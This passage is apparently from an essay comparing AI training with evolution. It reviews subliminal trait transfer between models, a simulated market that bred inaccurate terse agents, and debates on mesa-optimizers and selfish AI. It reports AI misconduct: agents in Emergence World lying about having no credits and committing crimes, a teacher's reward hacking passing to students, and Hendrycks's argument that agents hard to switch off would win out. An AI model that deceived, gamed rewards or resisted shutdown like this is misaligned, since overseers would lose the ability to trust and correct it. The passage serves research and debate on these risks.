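It usually worked only if the teacher and the student started as the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changed the shared connection strengths by a small amount *d*. For any piece of text, let *g* be the list of numbers that tells how much the model's output changes when each strength changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *g·d*, which means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. To reduce this difference, gradient descent changes the student's strengths in proportion to (*g·d*)*g*. The part of that change that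 lies in the teacher's direction, *d*, is proportional to

(*g·d*) × (*g·d*) = (*g·d*)²,

which cannot be negative. Whatever the text is about, learning to imitate the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst leaves it no further away. If the student starts from different strengths, it has a different *g*, and the product can be negative. The argument holds only for small changes, and it does not say how much of a trait will pass.

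A teacher model can pass on much of a preference just by using some numbers more often than others. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher produced each number, then replaced the numbers in ordinary sequences with random draws that had the same frequencies. In small models called Pythia, these sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In another family of models, OLMo, they passed on only 5% to 36%.

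Tang and colleagues also tested how much a shared starting point matters. When a Pythia model taught a copy of itself, 97% of the students were more likely to name the animal than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different random starting strengths and had read their training text in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 percentage points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two larger models from different families. The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is then usually tiny.

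Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by leaving a model's original connection strengths unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole network instead. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all of a small Pythia model, so "artifact" seems too strong, although the effect may well be weaker in larger models without LoRA.

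Nief and colleagues also found that the trait is much stronger in the context where the student learned it. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. The goblins, by contrast, spread well beyond the prompt under which OpenAI had rewarded them.

Traits more complicated than a favourite animal can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher tended to hack during a game-playing task. Students trained only on numbers it generated attempted to hack in 58.3% of their games.

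### Ten generations of owls

These experiments stop after one student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, to favour owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers that the first copy produced. That student produced the numbers for the next fresh copy, and so on. In each chain, only the first model's fine-tuning data contained the word "owl".

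The first model named owls in every answer when asked to choose an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, averaged over three chains. The unmodified model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The averages are probably higher than a typical chain would produce, because the researchers picked two of the three chains for the large share of their output that passed the filter. In a fourth chain the trait disappeared immediately, because the first model mostly answered in words and the filter left its student almost nothing to learn from.

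When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in much the same direction as the first model's did. Adding that difference to the original model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. A model can carry an inherited trait without showing it, much as a healthy person can carry a gene for a disease.

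Gilestro's work helps to explain why the owls faded while the goblins multiplied. He treats a model as a collection of items, such as facts or habits, that each appear in its output with some frequency, and the next model as learning from *n* samples of that output. In its simplest form, this process is identical to the Wright–Fisher model, biologists' standard description of genetic drift, which is change by chance in a finite population. A habit that appears in one sample out of 1,000 has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of being absent from a training set of 1,000 samples, in which case it is permanently lost unless something else supplies it.

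Drift eliminates rare habits, but on average it does not make any particular habit more common. Real networks aren't perfect copiers, and Gilestro found that some exaggerate common patterns while others blur them. Still, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that traits mostly faded or stayed level when each model learned from its predecessor's output. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own outputs, and this growth vanished when they restarted from the original model in each cycle. Copying alone therefore probably did not make goblins so common. The reward for creature words better explains the increase, and the reuse of old answers helps explain how the habit reached a model without the Nerdy personality.

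### Was this selection?

The goblin episode is easiest to describe as selection if one follows the answers instead of the models. Answers to the same question varied, and some mentioned goblins. Those answers received higher rewards, some of them became fine-tuning examples, and models trained on them wrote more answers of the same kind. This seems to meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, differential reproduction and heredity. The new model had to learn the habit, but this still counts as heredity, since the finches on Daphne Major also inherited their song by learning it.

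Even weak selection of this kind could be enough. If each round of training multiplied the frequency of goblins by 1.1, a 175% rise would take about 11 rounds, since 1.1¹¹ ≈ 2.85. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the number of rounds or the strength of the bias in each.

But much of the increase happened during reinforcement learning, which adjusted a single network and did not require copying answers into a new model. Later models inherited the habit only because OpenAI's staff collected old answers and trained the next model on them, and the staff could have stopped at any time. They had also set up the reward that favoured goblins, so the episode was at most a form of selective breeding.

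The habit could have been hereditary even though OpenAI was able to filter it out, since a breeder can also get rid of a hereditary trait by not breeding from the animals that have it. The filter also may not have been completely effective. In the owl experiments, a trait sometimes passed on even after researchers removed every mention of it from the training data, and OpenAI's account includes no figures for a model trained entirely after the fix.

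"Accidental breeding" seems the fairest description of how the goblins spread, because the habit was both inherited and selected for. A preference for owls was also inherited, but nothing favoured it after the first generation, and it dwindled. The malicious answers of Betley's model arose without inheritance or selection.

Even viewed as breeding, the episode produced only a small change, a fondness for one kind of metaphor, and there is no sign that it developed into anything more complex in later models. It did not split a lineage either, though Gilestro's experiments suggest how that might happen. Developers can combine two related models by averaging their connection strengths, which he compares to sexual reproduction. He found that this fails when the models have learned conflicting conventions, but not when they have merely drifted apart, and he likens the failure to the incompatibilities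 that make hybrids do badly. He did not observe such a split arising by itself.

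## Language-model agents placed under selection in a simulated market

OpenAI unintentionally produced a model that talked about goblins. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately put language-model agents under selection, to add some evidence to a largely theoretical dispute about whether AI systems could evolve on their own. In one of their markets, a charge for long answers led to a population of arithmetic agents that got nine out of ten questions wrong.

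### How the market worked

Each run began with 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. The researchers made these prompts by having the model rewrite one plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The researchers switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so an agent could write out its working only in its response.

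Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The two markets differed in what they charged for:

- In the accuracy market, each wrong answer cost 500 units.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit.

When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program deleted it. The program then picked a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round, and the model rewrote the parent's prompt with some variation. The new agent started with this prompt and 1,000 units. This arrangement meets Lewontin's three conditions for evolution.

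The payment rules put the agents under heavy pressure. In the accuracy market, an agent that is right with probability *p* makes an average profit per round of

100 − 500(1 − *p*) = 500*p* − 400,

so it has to be right 80% of the time to break even. The first agents were right only 37% of the time. At that rate an agent loses 215 units a round on average, and its starting money lasts about five rounds.

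In the token market, an agent's profit is 100 minus the number of tokens it uses. The first agents used 309 tokens on average. An agent that always used that many would lose 209 units a round, have 164 left after four rounds and go bankrupt in the fifth. To survive indefinitely, an agent had to average 100 tokens or fewer, and the quality of its answers did not affect its profit.

### What happened to the agents

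The researchers ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral condition ten times, with no payments or bankruptcies. There, the program deleted two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. The averages were:

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
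| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the final population from the leading founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The prompts are in English, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the accuracy market told the agent to work step by step and check its calculations. In the token market, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and another made silence mandatory.

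In 8 of the 10 token-market runs, the entire final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Most founders used far too many tokens and presumably went bankrupt at about the same time, which left many places for the offspring of an unusually terse founder. At the end, the agents still used 160 tokens on average, which loses 60 units a round, so the population had probably not finished adapting.

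Improvements had little time to build on one another. The accuracy market replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round, or about 18 per run, fewer than it started with. The token market replaced about 50 per run. Much of the change must therefore have come from removing bad prompts and copying good ones that existed early on. In Avida, by contrast, the difficult function appeared after 111 steps of descent.

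### Why the neutral condition matters

Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition, even though nothing favoured accurate agents. The rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, but it is too large to ignore. If luck were the only cause, accuracy should have fallen in about as many runs as it rose. The model may instead tend to add advice about care and clarity whenever it rewrites a prompt, a possibility that Pilgrim and colleagues call mutation bias.

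Mutation bias, rather than selection, may explain some of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market, since there was also a 29-point rise in the neutral condition. It probably contributed less than 29 points, because the neutral condition replaced more than twice as many agents and so gave the model more chances to rewrite prompts. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition. Selection may not have caused the increase in token use, which did not differ significantly between the two.

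The token market is more convincing, because accuracy and token use both fell there but drifted upwards in the neutral condition. However, the neutral populations started from ordinary prompts and weren't selected for terseness, so they don't show how the model rewrites a prompt that is already very terse. It might make such a prompt even terser, which would speed up the change that selection had begun.

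Pilgrim and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes lacked such a comparison. Over ten generations, its agents played a game in which they could give to one another, and new agents received advice from the most successful half of the previous generation. Cooperation increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased with GPT-4o. Either change could have come from selection or from the way each model writes new strategies.

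### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed even though the token market did not charge for mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents that answered at least one question, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring this gives 0.67, so differences in token use statistically account for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection did not create it. It probably exists because multiplying five-digit numbers takes many intermediate steps, and models do better when they write the steps down.

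Biologists call two characteristics correlated traits if they tend to change together because they share an underlying cause. Dairy cattle are a familiar example, since breeding them for higher milk yield also tended to make them less fertile. In the simplest version of the theory, when selection acts directly on only one trait, the other changes by

change in second trait = inherited covariance × strength of selection on first trait.

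The covariance measures how much the inherited parts of the two traits rise and fall together. Here it was positive, and selection favoured agents that used fewer tokens, so accuracy fell too.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew about the link between working and accuracy. They expect other correlations to be harder to anticipate, and cite as an example the malicious answers that models gave after fine-tuning on insecure code.

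Real AI services usually charge for tokens or limit them, so some pressure towards short answers is realistic. Paying full price for wrong answers is less realistic. The researchers acknowledge that bad agents should do worse where customers check the work, but customers often can't or don't.

### Selection without strategy

The agents that stopped doing their sums and still collected the money had no way to work out the payment rule, though their behaviour looks as if they had. Nobody told them about payments, balances or bankruptcy, and they had no feedback or memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts was not told the rules either, and the model behind the agents never changed.

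Fish and colleagues studied pricing agents that were instructed to seek profit and wrote plans for achieving it. In Pilgrim's token market, by contrast, terse prompts became common only because agents with them stayed solvent and supplied the next prompts. This is closer to how Ofria's digital organisms evolved to halt during his test.

### Natural selection or breeding?

Pilgrim and colleagues write that selection in their experiment "emerges from market dynamics rather than being specified as a fitness function". They later describe the design, more accurately, as "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function".

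Pilgrim's agents were bred for profit, since a program ranked them by how much they earned and selected which prompts to copy. The agents could use their money only to survive and could not reproduce, whereas Lenski's bacteria copied themselves. The fact that people wrote the market rules does not by itself make the process breeding, because Lenski also chose what went into his flasks.

A small change would bring the experiment closer to natural selection. Agents could spend their earnings on copying themselves, so the program would no longer rank them and choose which ones reproduce. People would still set the prices, as Ray wrote the rules of Tierra.

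Other researchers already openly use a market to breed agents. In *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, Constantine, Pan and Ganesh describe groups of agents that adapt through market profits and losses, with the aim of getting better at proving theorems.

Breeding can also produce a result that nobody wanted. In the token market, the score left out accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that selection can change language-model agents quickly and in directions that are not part of the payment rule, but not that such selection would start without somebody to build the copying step.

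### Agents that behaved unexpectedly without reproducing

Some better-known simulations from 2026 had much stranger results but no selection of this kind. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town of the same name, built by the company Emergence AI. The researchers ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents. In four of the copies, all the agents ran on a single model, which was different for each copy. The fifth copy used a mixture of all four models.

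The agents could visit more than 40 places and use more than 120 tools, including tools for voting, writing blogs, punching, stealing and burning buildings. They kept memories and diaries. They also needed energy, and an agent died if it ran out or if the others voted to remove it. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* reports these results from one representative run of each town, counting successful punches, thefts and arsons as crimes:

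| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 |

The paper by Akkil and colleagues reports 237 crimes for the mixed town instead of 352. It also reports that agents in the Claude town, which had appeared peaceful, sometimes told others that they had no credits left and would shut down when records showed they had money. The researchers confirmed 18 such false statements, more than in any other town.

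In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Emergence AI also reports that Claude agents, which were peaceful by themselves, began to intimidate and steal when placed with other models. However, the two Claude agents' 8,168 actions included only three crimes, all by the same agent. Grok agents changed more, and for the better. Crimes made up 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in their own town.

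The instructions also make some of the violence less surprising. Every agent's prompt listed punching as a way to gain influence, though it also stated that violence was criminal. The "conflict mediator" was told to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontations, and the "intel specialist" was told to take what it could.

New agents could join a town only if its residents voted to create them, and none ever joined. Residents of the mixed town approved a newcomer called Lux and wrote it a welcome letter, but it never appeared. Agents died without leaving copies, so their traits could not spread through descendants. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports the researchers' view that the agents had time to "evolve distinct personality traits". Here "evolve" means only gradual change, which can happen as an agent's diary fills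 up, without any selection among agents.

One run per town is also weak evidence of how much the model mattered. The ten agents in a town influence one another, so the town is one observation rather than ten. With one run from each of two towns, one will nearly always have more crime than the other, even if the models make no difference. In the market experiment, all ten runs of the accuracy market ended with higher accuracy than all ten runs of the token market. If the rules had made no difference, the chance of such a complete separation, in either direction, would have been 2 in 184,756, or about 1 in 92,000.

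Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern each time, so the contrast between the Claude and Gemini towns may well be real for these prompts. They make no statistical claims about the models. Emergence AI's chief executive was less cautious. In Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, he said that no amount of model-level guardrails could keep such systems predictable. The company has a commercial interest in the question, because it builds agent systems for businesses and recommends adding a separate, formally verified safety layer.

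A second round, Emergence World 2, followed in September. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that the company staged phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns, and that agents accepted false information without checking it. Agents also began to share expressions, such as "cold hands" for independent reviewers. Andrea Baronchelli, who has spent twenty years studying how groups settle on common words, was not very surprised. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) notes that each world ran only once, and that agents that interact repeatedly and remember earlier exchanges can be expected to develop some conventions.

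These expressions are a better candidate for evolution than the agents, because agents copied them from one another and some became common. But an expression can also become common by luck. To show selection, researchers would have to find that certain kinds of expression spread more often than they did in a control like Pilgrim's neutral condition, in which agents picked up expressions at random.

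## How learning and natural selection compare as processes

The token market changed its agents by copying some prompts and deleting others. GPT-3 learned to add because gradient descent repeatedly adjusted a single network. Parts of the mathematics of these two processes are the same, although the processes look very different. AI safety researchers disagree about how much the similarity matters, because some of them use human evolution to predict what training will produce.

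### Selection as a way of weighing evidence

The replicator equation describes selection without mutation. Suppose that type *i* makes up a fraction *xᵢ* of a population, and that each of its members leaves *wᵢ* offspring on average. Its share of the next generation is

*xᵢ*′ = *xᵢ wᵢ* / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average number of offspring across the whole population. Types that do better than average become more common.

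Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence. It has the same form:

P(*Hᵢ* | *E*) = P(*Hᵢ*) P(*E* | *Hᵢ*) / P(*E*).

P(*Hᵢ*) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence *E* arrives, and P(*E* | *Hᵢ*) is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. In *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, Harper (2009) matches the two equations term by term. A type's share of the population corresponds to P(*Hᵢ*), its fitness to P(*E* | *Hᵢ*), and the average fitness to P(*E*).

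If a variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 10% more offspring than the ordinary type, average fitness is 1.001 and the variant's share rises to 0.01 × 1.1 / 1.001 ≈ 1.1% in the next generation. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 1% chance of a disease should raise that estimate to exactly the same figure after seeing a symptom that is 1.1 times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. After 48 independent symptoms of that strength, the estimate would be about 50%, as would the variant's share after 48 generations. Selection cannot increase a type that does not exist, just as evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

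Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, concludes that natural selection, cultural evolution and science are all literally forms of inference. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, objects that natural selection matches Bayesian inference only in an infinite population without mutation. He prefers to treat each mutation as a small experiment, in which the parent is the control and selection keeps the changes that do no harm.

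Bayesian updating is also a special case of the replicator equation, as Harper points out, because the replicator equation lets a type's fitness depend on what else is in the population. Ray's parasites, for example, left few copies when hosts were scarce. In Bayesian updating, the probability of a symptom given a disease does not depend on how common the doctor thinks other diseases are. Savings accounts with different interest rates follow the replicator equation too, if *xᵢ* is each account's share of the total, but nobody would call their growth inference. Campbell and Iacovacci can therefore agree on all of the algebra and still disagree about whether evolution is a kind of inference.

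### Keeping the mutations that help

Selection needs a source of new variants, and a second result brings mutation in. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a very simple way to train a neural network:

1. Add a small random number to every connection strength.
2. Measure the network's error.
3. Keep the change if the error has not risen, and otherwise restore the old strengths.
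4. Repeat.

This procedure never calculates a slope, but as the mutations become very small, its average path over many runs provably approaches that of a form of gradient descent.

A network with one adjustable number, θ, makes the reason clear. Let its error be θ², so that the best value is 0, and start at θ = 1. Each mutation comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Positive mutations raise the error, so the procedure rejects them. Negative ones lower it, unless they are so large that they overshoot to beyond −1, which practically never happens. Half of the trials therefore change nothing, and the other half move θ downhill by about 0.08 on average. The average over all trials is

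0.1 / √(2π) ≈ 0.04.

Gradient descent instead calculates the slope of the error, which is 2θ, and moves θ downhill by the slope times a chosen learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.02, the first step is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, the same as the average change from a mutation trial. This first step is the same size on every run, whereas a single mutation trial might move θ by 0.2 or not at all.

The two methods differ again at θ = 0.5. The slope there is only 1, so the gradient step shrinks to 0.02, but half of all mutations still help and the average move is still 0.04. Keeping only improvements therefore corresponds to a version of gradient descent whose step length does not depend on the slope. Whitelam and colleagues recovered the ordinary version by sometimes accepting harmful mutations, accepting more harmful ones less often. They also tested the theory on a network with 7,489 adjustable numbers,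 where the average of 100 mutation runs closely followed gradient descent.

Although the two methods follow the same path on average, gradient descent is more practical for large networks. When a network has many connection strengths, most of a random mutation is in directions that don't affect the error. The average progress per trial stays at about 0.4 standard deviations, but the total length of the mutation grows with the square root of the number of strengths. For a network with GPT-3's 175 billion strengths, the progress would be roughly a millionth of the mutation's length. Gradient descent calculates a useful direction for all the strengths together, using only as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network.

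The theorem is exact only for vanishingly small mutations, and it covers only the simplest kind of evolutionary search, in which a single network produces a mutant that either replaces it or disappears. Whitelam and colleagues note that methods with interacting populations, or with mutations that change a network's layout, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. The theorem therefore has little bearing on Tierra's hosts and parasites, whose success depended on one another.

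### What evolution can and cannot learn

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asks which abilities evolution could produce in a reasonable time. He treats an organism as a rule that turns signals from its surroundings into a response. The organism gains a point when its response is the best one for the conditions and loses a point when it is not. A learner in general may study individual examples, but selection in this model acts only on each variant's total score. The population size and the number of generations must also stay within practical limits as the number of signals grows.

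Some rules can evolve under these restrictions. Suppose the best rule is to respond only when two particular signals out of *n* are both present. A mutation can add a signal to the current rule, remove one, or swap one for another. There are only about *n*² such mutations, so a population of moderate size can try them all. Valiant proved that rules of this type can evolve from any starting rule, provided that all combinations of signals are equally common.

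Natural selection cannot efficiently find a parity rule, which says to respond if an odd number of the signals in a certain group are present. A variant with all but one signal of the group right gives the best response exactly half of the time, which is no better than a variant with an entirely wrong group. Selection therefore has no partial success to favour. With 50 signals there are about 10¹⁵ possible groups, and evolution would have to search them more or less blindly. A learner that can examine individual cases can write each one as an equation, and usually needs only a few more than 50 cases to solve for the group.

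Avida's organisms evolved the EQU function only when they were also rewarded for easier functions. Valiant suggests that biological evolution proceeds in stages, each of which makes the next achievable.

Gradient descent uses more information than a total score, because it calculates how the error depends on each connection strength. But neural networks also struggle with large parity problems, where the gradient provides almost no useful information even when an answer is nearly correct.

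### Selection can run on any material

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that natural selection is an algorithm. Long division gives the same answer in pencil, ink or chalk, because the result depends on the steps, not the material. In the same way, Dennett argued, things that copy themselves will evolve if they inherit differences that affect how successfully they reproduce, whether or not they contain DNA. Tierra and Avida are good evidence for this.

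Selection can run on a computer, but not everything that improves on a computer does so by selection. Whether software evolves depends on which steps it goes through.

For ordinary software, even identifying the steps is difficult. In *What Software Evolution and Biological Evolution Don't Have in Common* (2006), Nehaniv, Hewitt and colleagues accepted a definition of Darwinian evolution that covers entities "of any sort whatsoever (organic or not)", but argued that the development of commercial software fits it badly. The individual could be the source code, an installed copy, a release or the organisation that produces the software. Nobody has convincingly defined a software gene, and it is unclear what it would mean for Windows 98 to interbreed with Windows 2000. Software also lasts because people maintain it, whereas organisms keep themselves alive, and the changes programmers make are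 far from random.

Nehaniv and colleagues compare large programs to coral reefs, since people add new code in layers on top of old code. They suggest that persistence with change could be used in place of heredity for systems in which nothing clearly reproduces. This would let biologists and engineers compare more systems, but a city would then count as evolving in much the same sense as a population of bacteria, which blurs the distinction that Lewontin's conditions draw.

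A trained model fits the idea of an individual better than Windows does, because its connection strengths form a definite file that anyone with access can copy exactly. But the model is not always the unit that passes on its traits. That unit was an answer in the goblin episode and a prompt in Pilgrim's market.

### Where the two processes part

Natural selection needs variation within a population. By the standard formula, which Iacovacci gives, selection raises average fitness in one generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. When 1% of a population has the 10% advantage, the gain is about 0.0001. When half of it does, the gain is about 0.0024, and when everyone does, it is zero. Gradient descent doesn't need variation, so it could keep improving the single network that the hide-and-seek players shared.

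The changes also arise differently. Mutations occur whether or not they will help, while gradient descent calculates which changes should reduce the error. But gradient descent, like selection, has no mechanism for accepting a worse result now in order to reach a better design later.

Developers choose what training rewards, whereas natural selection favours only what leaves more copies.

Language models also start with a large advantage over anything that evolved from scratch. They learn from a vast body of text that people built up over decades (Erden, 2025, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*), and much of that text records methods that took people far longer to work out. Comparing a few months of training with millions of years of evolution therefore leaves out most of the work that went into the model.

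### Passing on what one has learned

The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. This is mostly wrong for genes, but it fairly describes an AI system whose improvements carry over to its successor. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways in which a population might adapt when its environment changes. In its main example, the population grows fastest after the change if 60% of its members choose a certain action, but nearly all of them come from a lineage in which only 40% do. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage in which 60% already do.

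| Type of change | How the population adapts | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The better lineage outgrows the other | about 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other lineage also learns, closing 10% of the gap each generation, and passes this on | about 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, it also tries a modification that closes up to half of the gap | about 6.2 |

The last column gives the average time to eliminate 99% of the growth lost to poor behaviour. Most of the 145 generations pass while a rare lineage becomes common. The lineage has an advantage of about 0.081 per generation in the logarithm of its growth, so it needs roughly ln 9,999 / 0.081 ≈ 114 generations to reach half of the population. If it had started at 10% of the population, the whole process would have taken about 55 generations.

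These numbers illustrate the model and do not measure any real system. Lo and Zhao assume that learning and experiments always move behaviour in the right direction. They also leave out mutation, so a Darwinian population without the better lineage could never adapt. Both choices favour inherited learning, so its better performance in the model is unsurprising.

In their model, if an evaluator measures progress towards the wrong target, agents that try more modifications reach that target sooner, and their scores improve throughout. Natural selection still depends on reproduction, so the lineage with the right behaviour eventually takes over, though this can be very slow if the two targets are close. Ordinary training has no second test like this unless people add one.

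### Does human evolution predict what training will produce?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered what would happen if training produced a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Such a network might do well in training while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, and then behave badly in new situations. They used human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people mostly pursue other things, such as good food and company, and many use contraception.

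Human abilities grew enormously in the last few tens of thousands of years, although the brain changed little. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that AI systems might make a similarly rapid leap, with their abilities extending to many new areas while the methods that had kept them safe stopped working. He called this the "sharp left turn".

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the cause of the human leap in capabilities does not apply to AI. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while natural selection completes one generation. In most animals, nearly everything the brain has learned is lost at death, but human culture preserves some of it. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast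 as genetic evolution does. AI developers have no comparable loss to eliminate, because they put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result.

Pope also rejected the comparison with contraception. Hubinger's concern is about one trained system that meets new conditions, but each human brain learns afresh from its own surroundings. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two training runs on different data. Pope accepted that AI progress could still become very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, but he expected this to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture.

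Critics disputed Pope's account of the past. Many young animals learn by imitating their parents, so knowledge could pass between generations long before humans existed. The decisive event may have been that ideas began to be copied and varied, which started a second, faster kind of evolution. Nobody can be sure that AI has no equivalent if the cause of the human leap is unknown. Pope's defenders can reply that speech conveys far more than imitation does, which would preserve a weaker version of his account.

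They also disagreed about whether AI training really wastes so little of what models learn. The goblins show that a model can already pick up habits from its predecessors' answers, so the start of this kind of inheritance cannot cause a sudden leap in the future. But what a model learns from a prompt normally disappears when the conversation ends unless someone saves it, which resembles the loss at death that Pope considers peculiar to evolution.

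Another reply was that if people had turned out to care above all about leaving descendants, that would have been reassuring about AI, so the fact that they do not should be at least slightly worrying. The logic is sound, since an outcome can raise the probability of a hypothesis only if its opposite would lower it. But this rule does not determine the size of the change, and Pope could consistently answer that neither outcome would have been evidence about AI.

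*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes a compromise from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who replaces evolution with an intelligent designer called "Ev". Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. The comparison then depends on whether developers would leave a learning system unsupervised long enough to become something they had not planned, and no longer on whether natural selection resembles gradient descent.

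Apart from the point about evidence, very little of this argument is mathematical. Both sides could accept the theorems of Whitelam and Valiant, which do not address what goals a trained network will have or how fast a culture grows. The cause of the human leap is an open historical question. The rest of the dispute is about whether human evolution and AI training are similar enough to compare, and that depends on the claim. Even a loose similarity supports Hubinger's warning, because one case in which selection for an outcome produced minds with other goals shows that this can happen. A forecast of a sudden leap depends on the two processes throwing away similar amounts of learning, so Pope's objections are much stronger against that forecast than against Hubinger's warning.

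## Whether AI systems are bred or could evolve on their own

Hubinger and Pope disagreed about whether human evolution is a good guide to what training will produce. A separate dispute, which began in 2023, is about whether AI systems will themselves evolve and whether that would make them selfish. It led to an exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026. Both sides accept that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close current systems are to doing so.

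### Why competition might favour selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI agents meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, new agents resemble the older ones that developers copied or imitated, and some kinds spread more than others. He concludes that natural selection will act on AI and that only its strength is in question. He expects strong selection if there are many different agents, if they change quickly, and if companies or countries compete intensely.

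Hendrycks also argues that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others. The behaviour need not be intentional, since a male lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more cubs of his own whatever his motives. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. An agent that is hard to switch off will likewise outlast one that is easy to switch off, even if neither wants to survive. A careful developer cannot prevent this alone, because other developers will build agents that outcompete its own.

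The example about the law works only if breaking the law is still profitable after fines and lost customers. Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly. He says that an AI that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly, and by that standard the power loom was selfish too. Selection may well favour selfishness in this sense, but that is weak evidence that it will favour agents that resist their owners.

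### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, perhaps too easy to support Hendrycks's prediction. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, make this objection using a scheme from Peter Godfrey-Smith called Darwinian spaces. A Darwinian space is an imaginary graph with several axes, on which every evolving population has a position. The clearest cases of Darwinian evolution lie near one corner, and doubtful cases lie further away. The main axes are:

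| Axis | Clear Darwinian case | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | No errors for selection to act on, as with most computer viruses |
| Effect of small changes | Mostly small | Often ruinous |
| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Mostly luck |
| Reproductive parts | Special cells, such as eggs and sperm | No special cells, as in slime moulds |
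| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | From many unrelated sources |
| Foresight | None | Someone predicts the effects of changes and chooses among them |

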